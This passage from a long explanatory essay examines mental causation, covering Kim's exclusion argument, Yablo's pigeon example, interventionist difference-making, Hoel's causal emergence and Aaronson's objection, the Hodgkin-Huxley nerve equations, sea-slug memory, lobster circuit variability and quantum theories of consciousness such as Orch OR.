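Kim also argued that the problem does not spread from one level to the next. A table that weighs ten kilograms can crush a foot, which none of its molecules could do alone. Having certain kinds of parts in a certain arrangement is a physical property of the whole table, and it doesn't compete with the properties of the separate parts. In Kim's view, competition arises only between a property defined by its role, such as being a decision, and the physical property that fills that role in the same object.

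This lets water count as a cause, if being water just is consisting of H₂O molecules. It works less well for eyes, because octopus and human eyes differ in structure. Kim would have to treat eyes as he treated decisions, and say that each one works through its own physical arrangement. Each eye would still have its effects, but eyes would no longer be a single kind of cause.

Ned Block raised a further difficulty in 2003. If each level loses its causal powers to the one below, and physics has no lowest level, those powers drain away altogether. Kim answered that if a property of a molecule is identical to an arrangement of its atoms, no causal power drains from one to the other. This answer works only where such identities hold.

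Other philosophers avoid the competition between physical and higher-level causes by giving each its own effect. When someone hails a taxi, the brain state might explain the exact movement of the arm, while the decision explains why the movement was a way of hailing a taxi. But in the circumstances, a brain state sufficient for that movement is also sufficient for hailing the taxi. So the two causes still compete unless being a cause requires something other than being sufficient for the effect.

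### The pigeon and the scarlet target

Stephen Yablo made that case in 1992 with the example of a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at red things and nothing else. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. The question is whether she pecked because the target was red or because it was scarlet.

Yablo imagines a pigeon, Sophie, who is trained to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet target. The target's being scarlet was sufficient to make her peck, so by the reasoning of the exclusion argument its being red did nothing, even though nothing can be scarlet without being red. Yet redness is plainly the better explanation, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target. Yablo said that causes should be proportional to their effects, including everything that matters and nothing that doesn't. By that standard "scarlet" is too specific, and "coloured" is too general because Sophie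 would have ignored a blue target.

Yablo concluded that the scarlet did not make the pigeon peck, which seems too strong. In 2012, Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober considered a quantity Y that depends on another quantity X and equals 6 when X is either 3 or 22. If X is 3, it would be odd to deny that this caused Y to be 6 just because 22 would have had the same effect.

Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, agrees with them but treats proportionality as a matter of degree. "The colour made her peck" is false because it implies that she would peck at any colour. "The scarlet made her peck" is true, though it omits that other reds would also have worked. On this milder view, the woman's brain state did cause her to stand, but her decision is the more informative cause.

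Yablo also thought that a decision is related to its brain state as red is to scarlet. Worley (1997), in *Determination and mental causation*, argues that this is false on two common accounts of the mind. *Crimson brain, red mind* adds that different shades of one colour exclude each other, whereas different physical realisations of one mental state need not. These objections weaken Yablo's explanation of why the decision and the brain state don't compete as causes. They don't affect the lesson of the pigeon example, which requires only that several lower-level states would have had the same effect.

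### Changing the cause to see whether the effect changes

Under James Woodward's "interventionist" theory of causation, one variable causes another if someone could change the second by intervening on the first, without affecting the second by any other route. By this test, a barometer's reading does not cause rain.

In 2009 the philosophers List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, applied a related idea to Kim's argument. They said that F makes a difference to G if two conditions hold:

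- In every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present.
- In every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

Suppose a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 milligrams, and patients recover if they take 150 or more but not if they take less. A man takes 150 and recovers. "More than 50 milligrams" fails the condition about presence, because 100 would not have cured him. "Exactly 150" fails the condition about absence, because 200 would also have cured him. "At least 150" meets both conditions, so it made the difference.

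Their main example comes from Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech, which recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A computer program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Many different sequences of firing have the same average rate, so many patterns of firing can realise the same intention.

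If N₁, the neural pattern on a particular occasion, had been absent, another pattern would probably have realised the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached for the fruit. N₁ was therefore sufficient but fails the condition about absence. The intention meets both conditions, so the mental cause excludes the neural one, which is the reverse of what Kim feared.

This does not always happen. Suppose that three patterns could realise the intention, and that the monkey never reaches without it. The result depends on which patterns would make it reach:

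| Patterns that lead to reaching | Does the intention make the difference? | Does N₁ make the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| N₁, N₂ and N₃ | Yes | No, because N₂ or N₃ would have done as well |
| N₁ only | No, because N₂ and N₃ realise it without any reaching | Yes |
| N₁ and N₂ | No, because N₃ realises it without any reaching | No, but "N₁ or N₂" does |

If N₂ and N₃ were not real possibilities in the circumstances, the intention and N₁ would both pass the test, and neither would exclude the other. List and Menzies conclude that the exclusion principle holds in some systems and fails in others, so it is not the truth about the concept of causation that Kim supposed it to be.

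The micro variable is also the better explanation when the effect is specified more finely. The intention explains why the monkey reached for the fruit, but if N₂ would have sent its hand along a slightly different path, only N₁ explains the exact path it took. A macro variable can fail to explain ordinary effects too. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave the example of total cholesterol, which combines a form that promotes heart disease with one that doesn't. The effect on the heart of raising the total by a certain amount depends on which form increases, so a doctor has to measure the two separately.

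The monkey example gives less support for mental causes than List and Menzies suggest. An average firing rate is a physical variable, and it passes the test as well as the intention does. So the example shows that a coarse variable can do better than a fine one, not that mental variables do better than physical ones. A prediction that is wrong a third of the time also does not establish that the finer pattern makes no difference. The mental description has a clearer advantage across species, because no single firing rate would cover both a monkey and an octopus reaching for food.

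### Dependence and production

Michael Baumgartner objected in 2009 that Woodward's theory, as it then stood, supported Kim. On that theory, a proper intervention on the woman's decision must change it while holding the other causes of her standing fixed. Those causes include the brain state that realises the decision, and nobody can change the decision while keeping that brain state fixed. No proper intervention is possible, so on this theory the decision causes nothing.

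Woodward replied that experimenters should hold fixed only what could vary independently. This must be right, since a rule requiring them to hold everything else fixed would also prevent temperature from causing anything. Physicists accept heating a balloon as a test of whether heat makes it expand, even though the speeds of its molecules change too.

Kim's deeper objection was that a cause must produce its effect, and that making a difference to whether the effect occurs is not enough. In the soprano example, if God had resolved to protect the glass unless the note meant "shatter", the breaking would depend on the meaning, but intuitively the pitch alone would still produce it. Similarly, a person's standing up might depend on her decision only because the decision depends on a brain state that actually produces the movement.

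The example is not very persuasive, because the meaning does matter in that story, by way of God's policy. Production of Kim's kind is also hard to find in fundamental physics. The Schrödinger equation fixes earlier states from later ones as well as later from earlier, and nothing in it marks one event as producing another. So if causation requires production and not just dependence, electrons may not cause anything either.

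Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, argues that the premises of the exclusion argument do not fit well with any systematic view of causation. If a cause is whatever suffices for an effect, closure is plausible, but there is no reason why an effect should have only one cause. If a cause is whatever makes the difference to an effect, the effect may well have only one cause, but closure does not guarantee that this cause is the detailed physical state. Kim needs a single meaning of "cause" that makes both premises true. The best candidate is production, which is also the hardest to find in physics.

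### Measuring causes in bits

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a bolder claim, that higher-level causes can be stronger than lower-level ones. He introduced the theory of causal emergence in 2013 with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains its measure, effective information. An experimenter sets a system to each of its n states equally often and observes the next state. Effective information is the number of bits of uncertainty about the next state that knowing the setting removes:

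EI = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the setting)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. One of Hoel's examples has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead to state 1, 2 or 3 with probability ⅓ each, and state 4 always leads back to itself.

At the micro level, the experimenter chooses each state a quarter of the time. All four states are then equally likely at the next step, so the total uncertainty is 2 bits. After a setting of 1, 2 or 3, three equally likely outcomes remain, which is log₂3 or 1.58 bits. After a setting of 4, no uncertainty remains. The average is ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so

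EI = 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits

Now group states 1, 2 and 3 into a macro state A, and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B, so the grouping meets the commuting condition exactly. If the experimenter chooses A and B half the time each, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the setting removes all of it:

EI = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The macro description therefore has 0.19 bits more effective information, and Hoel says that causation has emerged at the macro level. He compares the grouping to an error-correcting code. Sending a twelve-bit message through the four micro states takes six steps and will probably introduce several errors. Sending it through A and B takes twelve steps but introduces no errors.

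The measure is also a product of two factors:

EI = log₂n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor and 0 if the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same successor. Determinism minus degeneracy is 0.41 for the four micro states and 1 for the two macro states. Grouping the states halves log₂n, from 2 to 1, but more than doubles this difference, so their product, effective information, increases. Hoel also found an increase in a network of six logic gates with no randomness, because many of its micro states lead to the same successor.

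### Aaronson's objection

Aaronson read the 2016 paper and concluded that the result came down to "a normalization issue". The two calculations describe different experiments. An experimenter who chooses each of the four micro states equally often chooses A three-quarters of the time and B only a quarter. With those probabilities, the macro description gives

¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂4 = 0.81 bits

which is exactly the micro figure. The comparison also works in reverse. To choose A and B equally often, an experimenter could choose states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each and state 4 half the time. The micro description then gives 1 bit as well. Whichever experiment one picks, the two descriptions tie.

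In general, the macro description can predict as well as the micro description but no better, so long as both use the same experiment, because anyone who knows the micro state can work out the macro state. Hoel's own comparison with codes supports this, since a good code lets people use more of a channel's capacity without increasing that capacity.

Hoel's five-page response did not change Aaronson's mind. In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel (2026) still recommends weighting the states at each level equally. People test whether a switch controls a light bulb by trying it up and down, without weighting the two positions by how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each.

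That is a good account of how to test a switch, but it does not justify the comparison. Each time the experimenter puts the switch up, its atoms are in some particular arrangement. Someone who knew each arrangement could predict whether the bulb lights at least as well as someone who knew only the switch's position. The micro description scores lower because its score is based on a different, hypothetical experiment.

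In *Consilience in Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2025) tried to show that the finding of stronger causation at the macro scale does not depend on one measure. They examined a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. Their test system had 16 micro states in two groups of eight and always jumped from one group to the other. They handled the possible interventions in three ways: weighting them equally, weighting them by how often the system visits each state on its own, and considering only states close to the actual one. Every measure found stronger causation at the macro scale in at least some cases.

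They accept Aaronson's mathematical point. When the weights come from the system's own behaviour, effective information becomes ordinary mutual information, and its average is never higher at the macro level. But they deny that mutual information measures causation. For example, in a ring of devices that each copy their neighbour, the mutual information is zero if all of them always display 0, even though each one controls the next. They are right, but Aaronson's objection requires only that both levels use the same interventions, not that the weights come from observation.

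### The revised theory

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, dropped the factor log₂n from the measure, leaving determinism minus degeneracy. In the four-state example, the score rises from 0.41 at the micro level to 1 at the macro level when each level weights its own states equally. If the macro level uses the weights that Aaronson demanded, ¾ and ¼, the score still rises from 0.41 to 0.81. Hoel can therefore say that causal emergence no longer depends on changing the distribution.

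Both descriptions give 0.81 bits, however, and the remaining gain arises because the new score divides this by the largest number of bits possible at each level, which is 2 for four states and 1 for two. The score measures efficiency, much like Shalizi and Moore's comparison of how much of a description's information helps with prediction. Efficiency is a real advantage of the macro description and depends on how the system behaves, but it is not extra influence over what happens next.

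In Hoel's own test case, eight micro states form two groups of four, and the system moves at random within whichever group it starts in. Because the groups are the same size, choosing each micro state equally often also selects each group equally often. The old measure is 1 bit at both levels and so shows no emergence, as Aaronson's diagnosis would predict. The new measure rises from one-third for the micro states to 1 for the groups.

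Hoel bases the revision on two ideas that he finds in nearly every measure of causation. A cause is sufficient to the extent that the effect follows it, and necessary to the extent that the effect would not have occurred without it. In the four-state example, state 2 leads to state 1 only a third of the time, whereas A always leads to A, partly because A is a less specific effect and so easier to bring about. State 2 also always leads to A. As with the scarlet target, it is sufficient but not necessary, because states 1 and 3 would have led to A too.

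The original theory picked out one level as the most powerful, which could exclude the micro level. The revised theory lets several levels contribute. Hoel first calculated these contributions along a single path from fine to coarse groupings. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extended the calculation to every possible grouping, and there are 4,140 of these for just eight states. A grouping contributes if its score is higher than that of every finer grouping that leads to it. In one system with five states, only five of the 52 groupings contributed. The largest contribution came from the one that put the starting state, the two states in a cycle and the two final states into separate groups, which is how most people would describe the system.

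So the method can find sensible descriptions without anyone specifying them in advance. But Jansma and Hoel no longer require a grouping to meet the commuting condition. They report that checking for it made no significant difference, though they don't show the data. A grouping that fails the condition badly has no reliable law of its own, so it would be odd to credit it with causing anything. Jansma and Hoel also suggest that human freedom requires psychology to be one of the contributing levels, but their largest systems have 40 states, and nobody has made the calculation for a brain.

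### Noise and fundamental physics

Under the revised measure, a grouping can still outscore the micro level only if the micro level has randomness or convergence. If every micro state leads to exactly one successor, and no two share a successor, determinism is 1 and degeneracy is 0, so no grouping can score higher. According to Albantakis in Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, physicists often object that noise is only what their models leave out.

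Quantum mechanics makes this objection serious. Different states of an isolated system never merge under the Schrödinger equation. Among the three main solutions to the measurement problem, only collapse theories add real randomness. Whether causal emergence exists at the most basic level may therefore depend on which solution is right.

Hoel replies that only a model of the whole universe could be completely free of noise, and that nobody could intervene on such a model from outside. That is a reasonable defence of causal emergence in neurons or genes, which scientists always study as parts of something larger. But the gain then depends on where the scientist draws the system's boundary. A neuron may look noisy because the description leaves out the molecules around it, and adding them would remove at least some of the noise.

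### Making a difference without adding a force

The pigeon and monkey examples still support the claim that a higher-level cause can make a difference to an effect even when its exact physical details do not. The woman would probably still have stood up if her neurons had fired in a slightly different pattern that realised the same decision. If she had decided to stay, she would have remained in her chair. If both statements are true, it was her decision rather than the exact firing pattern that made the difference. This is a kind of causal autonomy, because someone who wants to know what would have kept her in the meeting should look at her reasons and can ignore most of the details of her brain.

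This account does not require her decision to exert a force on any particle. The Hamiltonian needs no extra term, and a physicist who could follow every electron would predict the same movements. The physics of her brain and body also determines whether small changes in the pattern would have altered what she did. Reductive physicalists can accept all of this, and so can Kim, who could say that her decision is a physical state described at the right level of detail.

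Not every mental state qualifies as a higher-level cause. A conscious experience that never affected anything would fail both the interventionist test and Hoel's. Even an ordinary decision passes only if behaviour depends little on how the brain realises the decision, which neuroscientists have to establish case by case. The woman's colleagues could test her decision more simply by telling her that the six o'clock train had been cancelled.

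## From ion channels to mental functions

When the woman stood up, impulses travelled along nerve fibres from her spinal cord to her thighs. Physiologists can explain such impulses in great detail using equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction* (1952). This explanation is probably the best example of reduction in neuroscience, and it makes no direct use of quantum mechanics.

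### The nerve impulse

Hodgkin and Huxley studied squid, which have a nerve fibre about half a millimetre thick. At rest, the inside of the fibre has a slightly negative voltage compared with the outside. An impulse is a brief reversal of this voltage that travels along the fibre. In modern notation, the equations are:

I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − E_K) + g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) + g_L(V − E_L)

dn/dt = α_n(1 − n) − β_n n

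dm/dt = α_m(1 − m) − β_m m

dh/dt = α_h(1 − h) − β_h h

I is the total current through a square centimetre of the fibre's membrane, and V is the voltage across it. Each term on the right of the first equation is a separate current:

- C dV/dt charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor.
- g_K n⁴(V − E_K) is the flow of potassium ions. The membrane's greatest possible conductance for potassium is g_K, and n⁴ is the fraction of it in use. At the voltage E_K, as many potassium ions enter as leave.
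- g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) is the flow of sodium ions, with m³h as the fraction in use.
- g_L(V − E_L) is a small leak of chloride and other ions.

The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1, and the rates α and β at which they change depend on the voltage. For example, β_n is 0.125 exp(−v/80) per millisecond at 6.3 °C, where v is how far V is above its resting value, in millivolts. If a stimulus raises V far enough, m rises quickly and sodium ions rush in, which raises V further. Then h falls and n rises, so the sodium current stops and potassium ions flow out until V returns to its resting value.

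Hodgkin and Huxley used the fourth power because the potassium conductance rises only after a delay but falls without one. That would happen if potassium could cross the membrane only where four independent particles were all in position. If each particle has probability n of being in position, the probability that all four are in position is n⁴. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that this interpretation was "unlikely to provide a correct picture of the membrane". They had started with a theory in which molecules carried sodium across, but it implied an early outward current that they did not find. Brown (2022) explains in *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers* that they wanted a mechanism but settled for equations without one.

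Hodgkin and Huxley found the constants in their equations by holding the voltage at fixed values and measuring the current. They then calculated what would happen if the voltage could change freely. For a travelling impulse, they had to guess the speed and work through the equations step by step. A wrong guess sent the calculated voltage towards plus or minus infinity, while the right one returned it to its resting value. Cambridge's computer was out of action, so Huxley used a hand-cranked calculator. According to Brown, one travelling impulse took him three weeks.

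The calculation gave a constant K of 10.47 per millisecond, from which the speed follows:

speed = √(Ka/2RC)

Here a is the fibre's radius (0.0238 centimetres), R is the resistivity of the fluid inside it (35.4 ohm centimetres) and C is one microfarad per square centimetre. The calculated speed is 18.8 metres per second, 11 per cent below the 21.2 measured in the same fibre. This is impressive because they had not adjusted any constant to fit the speed. The equations also gave roughly the right threshold for setting off an impulse, and the right delay before a fibre can fire again. The equations were less accurate for ion exchange, giving too little for sodium and too much for potassium.

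The Hodgkin-Huxley equations contain no wave function. Quantum mechanics determines how the membrane's molecules hold together and change shape, but those details affect the equations only through measured constants. Hodgkin and Huxley saw "little hope" of calculating the conductances from first principles.

As *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out, Hodgkin and Huxley's papers never mentioned ion channels, the proteins whose pores let ions through. Biologists later found that a potassium channel has four subunits, each with its own voltage sensor, so the idea of four particles was better than its inventors expected. They were somewhat lucky, since a fifth or sixth power might have fitted their data better. They also reasoned from how steeply sodium conductance rises with voltage that something carrying about six electron charges must move inside the membrane.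 Physiologists detected the tiny current from such movements in 1973, and *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* recounts their efforts to explain how the sensors work.

In 2012 Morten Jensen and colleagues simulated a potassium channel atom by atom as a change of voltage closed it. The simulated atoms obeyed Newton's laws. Quantum mechanics came in only through the formulas for the forces between atoms, which chemists had partly fitted to quantum calculations. Explaining the nerve impulse from quantum mechanics therefore takes several steps, and researchers have tested each separately but never derived the whole sequence at once.

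The equations are also a coarse-graining with limits. Single channels open and close at random, but a millimetre of the squid's fibre contains tens of millions of them, so the fluctuations nearly cancel. Simulations suggest that in the thinnest nerve fibres, about a tenth of a micrometre across, one channel opening by chance can set off an impulse. *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* questions whether the equations fully describe even the impulse, which they treat as purely electrical. A real impulse also slightly warms the fibre and changes its thickness. The equations are nearly complete for predicting how fast the voltage change travels, but they do not cover these other effects.

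### A memory in a sea slug

A simple form of memory, unlike a nerve impulse, is arguably a mental function. Eric Kandel and his colleagues traced one such form from behaviour to molecules in the sea slug *Aplysia*. The slug pulls in its gill when someone lightly touches its siphon, a small spout. After an electric shock to the tail, it reacts more strongly to the same touch. The effect of one shock fades within about an hour, but four shocks a day for four days can change the reflex for weeks.

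About 24 sensory neurons in the siphon connect to six motor neurons that move the gill, both directly and through other neurons. After a shock, an impulse in a sensory neuron affects a motor neuron more strongly because the sensory neuron releases more chemical transmitter at the synapse, the junction between the two neurons.

At the molecular level, the shock causes other neurons to release serotonin onto the ends of the sensory neurons. The serotonin makes the sensory neurons produce cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule that activates the enzyme protein kinase A. The enzyme alters potassium channels so that they carry less current. Because potassium current ends an impulse, each impulse then lasts longer, so more calcium enters and the neuron releases more transmitter. Kandel's group tested this by injecting the enzyme into sensory neurons, which strengthened the connection without any shock.

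When the shocks are repeated, the enzyme also enters the cell's nucleus and helps switch on genes, and the neuron grows new synapses. Slugs with the long-lasting memory had about twice as many sensory nerve endings as untrained ones. In neurons grown in a dish, drugs that stop cells from making proteins prevented the lasting change but not the brief one.

Different questions about the slug have their answers at different levels:

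| Question | Level at which the answer is complete |
|---|---|
| Why does a touch now have a stronger effect? | Synapse: the sensory neurons release more transmitter |
| Why does the slug move its gill and not something else? | Circuit: those neurons connect to the gill's motor neurons |
| Why do some memories last an hour and others weeks? | Molecules: only the lasting ones need new proteins |
| Why is a stronger reflex useful? | Behaviour and surroundings: one injury often means more danger |

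A list of the molecules would not show that they store a memory, because cyclic AMP and protein kinase A also make liver cells release sugar. The change in the slug is a memory because of where the neurons connect and what happened to the animal. These are physical facts too, so the example supports determination, but they are not facts about any single molecule. The account is also incomplete, because other neurons in the circuit change as well, and the direct connections explain only part of the reflex.

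Researchers have made some progress in explaining more complicated memories. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues at MIT marked the neurons that were active while mice received shocks in one box. When they used light to reactivate those neurons in a different box, the mice froze in fear. This is good evidence that those cells store at least part of the memory. But freezing is only a crude sign of what a mouse remembers, and no one can yet find a specific belief, such as that a train leaves at six, in a person's synapses.

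### Different circuits with the same rhythm

If a memory consists of changes to synapses, each synapse might need an exact strength. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested whether this is true of synapses in a circuit that controls part of a lobster's stomach. Three groups of neurons in the circuit fire in bursts, always in the same order, producing the pyloric rhythm. This rhythm is far simpler than a thought, but the circuit is small enough for researchers to simulate millions of versions of it.

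They used one model neuron for each group and seven synapses. They chose five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third. Four of the synapses could have five different strengths and the other three could have six, which gives

5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits

Of these, 4,047,375 (20 per cent) fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of a cycle, with recordings from 99 lobsters. They accepted a circuit only if every feature was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the original set.

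The successful circuits varied widely. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce the rhythm, given suitable synapses. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum tested. The seventh, from the second neuron to the third, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits, though the study tried strengths up to 100. This synapse is also weak in real lobsters. When the team searched for circuits that matched a chosen one to within 10 per cent on all 15 features, it still found groups of 534, 633 and 207 circuits.

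This is a quantitative example of multiple realisability, which philosophers usually argue for with examples such as pain in octopuses. The 2.2 per cent depends on which strengths the researchers chose to try, so it shouldn't be taken too literally. The circuits also all consist of the same kinds of parts, so they differ from each other much less than an octopus's brain differs from a person's. And nearly 98 per cent of the circuits failed, so the rhythm is far from independent of its physical basis. Circuits with identical synapses but different neurons sometimes produced completely different activity, so a map of the connections would not be enough to predict it.

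Real circuits may vary less than the simulated ones. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues critically examine the conclusion, drawing on their own experiments and models. But physiologists have found that the conductances of the same identifiable neuron differ severalfold between animals. A later study of 100 models with similar rhythms, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, suggests that the properties of the neurons matter more to the rhythm than the strengths of the synapses.

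Two circuits that behave alike may respond differently to a change. Eve Marder's group found that the neural rhythms of different crabs look similar at ordinary temperatures but break down in different ways when the neurons get too warm. A description of the rhythm alone is therefore self-contained within a normal range of temperatures, but outside that range the rhythm also depends on differences between the circuits that the description leaves out.

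### How long superpositions last in a brain

Everything so far is compatible with treating the brain as a classical system whose parts get their properties from quantum mechanics. A few scientists think this leaves out something essential because they believe the brain also uses superpositions, much as a quantum computer does. The obvious objection is that entanglement with the surroundings suppresses interference, a process called decoherence.

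Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would decohere. About a million sodium ions enter a typical nerve fibre during an impulse, so each of them would be in a superposition of being inside and outside the membrane. The membrane is about 10 nanometres thick, and the water molecules and ions around it have wavelengths of about 0.03 nanometres, so one collision is enough to distinguish inside from outside. A single ion would decohere in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and a superposition of a million ions would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A neuron takes at least 10⁻⁴ seconds to fire, and no plausible change to the assumptions would make the superposition last that long.

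Tegmark adds that even a well-shielded quantum process would decohere as soon as it affected the neurons. He is right, but this proves less than he suggests, because a quantum computer also decoheres when someone reads its answer, and the answer still depends on the earlier superposition. Ruling out quantum computation in the brain would require showing that nothing there stays coherent for long enough before affecting the neurons.

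The physicist Henry Stapp's reply, also called *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), avoids the problem differently, with a theory in which rapid decoherence is essential and a person's thoughts can still influence the brain. Tegmark's calculation does not refute this theory. But the theory, like Wigner's idea, adds a new influence of mind on matter, and the experiments on nerves and synapses show no sign of one.

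### Penrose and Hameroff's proposal

The best-known quantum theory of the mind comes from the mathematician Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that mathematicians can recognise truths that no fixed computer program could prove, so their understanding cannot be computation. Most logicians reject this argument, because it assumes that mathematicians can know their own reasoning to be consistent. Penrose concluded that physics must contain a process no computer could imitate, and he looked for it in the collapse of the wave function. He proposed that a superposition of two arrangements of mass collapses by itself after a time

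t = ħ/E_G

where E_G is the gravitational energy associated with separating the two arrangements. The more mass is involved, the sooner the collapse comes.

Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that support cells and help transport materials inside them. Their walls are made of a protein called tubulin. In the theory, called Orch OR, many tubulins enter a superposition of slightly different shapes, and when it collapses, the person has a moment of experience and the neurons' activity changes. Penrose and Hameroff originally aimed for collapse after 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second. That requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, according to *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026).

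Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last only 10⁻¹³ seconds. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* (2002), Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied that Tegmark had analysed the wrong superposition. He considered a disturbance in two places at least 24 nanometres apart, whereas Orch OR concerns atomic nuclei displaced by about their own width, a distance ten million times smaller. They also treated tubulin as having a positive and a negative end instead of a net charge. They agreed with Tegmark that a neuron is unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and not firing.

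| Superposition | Estimated duration (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Neuron firing and not firing (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| Microtubule (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Microtubule with ordered water and a protein gel around it (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The correction about distance seems fair, but the resulting coherence time is still more than a hundred times shorter than the 25 milliseconds the theory needs. The estimate in the last row is long enough only if energy from the cell keeps the surrounding water orderly enough to protect the superposition. Hagan and colleagues also objected that Tegmark's formula makes coherence last longer as the temperature rises. *Quantum Models of Mind* replied that their criticism of his calculation contained a mistake about the temperature regime.

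In 2014, supporters began basing the collapse time on vibrations that one laboratory had reported in microtubules. Ma and Wang give an example of 10⁻⁷ seconds. Coherence then has to last for a much shorter time, but the superposition has to include about 10¹⁵ tubulins. This is hardly easier to achieve, because decoherence rates add up across particles, as they did for Tegmark's million ions.

Physicists have also tested the collapse itself, which in some versions would make charged particles give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Their results, reported in 2021, ruled out the simplest version of a closely related model by Lajos Diósi. They did not rule out Penrose's own proposal, which does not clearly predict the radiation, partly because he has not fully specified the collapse process.

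### What the experiments with anaesthetics found

Quantum effects occur in living things. A rod cell in the eye can respond to a single photon, so whether a person sees a very faint flash may depend on one quantum event. Ordinary nerve impulses then carry the signal onward. To show that thought depends on quantum effects in a stronger sense, experimenters would have to change a quantum process in the brain without altering the ordinary chemistry, and find that thinking or consciousness changed.

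Orch OR's supporters look for evidence in anaesthesia. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* sets out their view that anaesthetics bind to oily regions of tubulin and disrupt its quantum behaviour. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes an experiment that measured how far energy from absorbed light travels through microtubules in solution. The distance fell from 6.6 nanometres to 5.8 with the anaesthetic isoflurane and to 5.6 with another, etomidate. This may well be a quantum effect, but it was not measured in a brain, and it involved light energy rather than the superposed shapes the theory proposes.

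Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, repeatedly gave eight male rats the anaesthetic isoflurane and timed how long each took to lose the ability to turn over when placed on its back. After several sessions they injected epothilone B, a drug that binds to and stabilises microtubules, and then continued the sessions. The people taking the measurements did not know which injections contained the drug.

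After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds, and seven of the eight were slower. Every session with the drug came after every session without it, so the rats might instead have grown tolerant of isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could add at most about 40 seconds, and the times had not been rising before the injection. But four other rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds over about 70 days. When the team left out eight outlying measurements, the interval for the drug's effect fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, which tolerance of 40 seconds could explain. Testing an untreated group on the same days would have separated the drug's effect from tolerance.

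Ma and Wang report that a later study broadly replicated the effect in mice with other drugs that act on microtubules. *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that ran the rat experiment, describes the later study as a dramatic confirmation. These studies support the claim that microtubules affect anaesthesia, but they don't show that the effect is quantum. Neurons use microtubules to transport materials, so a drug that alters them could change how synapses work, and Khan and colleagues accept that their results may fit classical theories.

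Other changes make mice resist anaesthetics too, so resistance is poor evidence for a quantum theory in particular. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* reports that mice became resistant when researchers altered a single amino acid in a calcium channel so that isoflurane no longer activated it. *Parafacial GABAergic neurone ablation induces behavioural resistance to volatile anaesthetic-induced hypnosis* describes resistance in mice that had lost one group of neurons in the brainstem.

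Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez made a more direct claim in 2022. They reported that brain scans of awake people contained a signal, in time with the heartbeat, that only entanglement could explain. Critics think blood flow and ordinary magnetic effects could produce it. Ma and Wang had found no independent replication by April 2026.

Comparing isotopes is a better method, because isotopes of an element have almost the same chemistry but can differ in nuclear spin, which is a quantum property. The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed that the spins of phosphorus nuclei store quantum information in the brain, inside clusters of calcium and phosphate. In mice, xenon isotopes with nuclear spin were weaker anaesthetics than those without it. But experimenters also injected two calcium isotopes, one with nuclear spin and one without, into the brains of anaesthetised mice. Both were equally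 effective at reversing the deepening of anaesthesia that followed a loss of calcium.

Even the xenon result need not involve lasting superpositions across many neurons. Nuclear spin can change the rate of some chemical reactions by affecting pairs of electrons for a fraction of a second, and a change in reaction rates could alter how neurons fire. Experimenters would have to rule out this simpler explanation to support Fisher's theory or Orch OR. Even then, a quantum brain process, like a classical one, could explain what people do without explaining their experience.

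## Whether a mind is related to a brain as a program is to a computer

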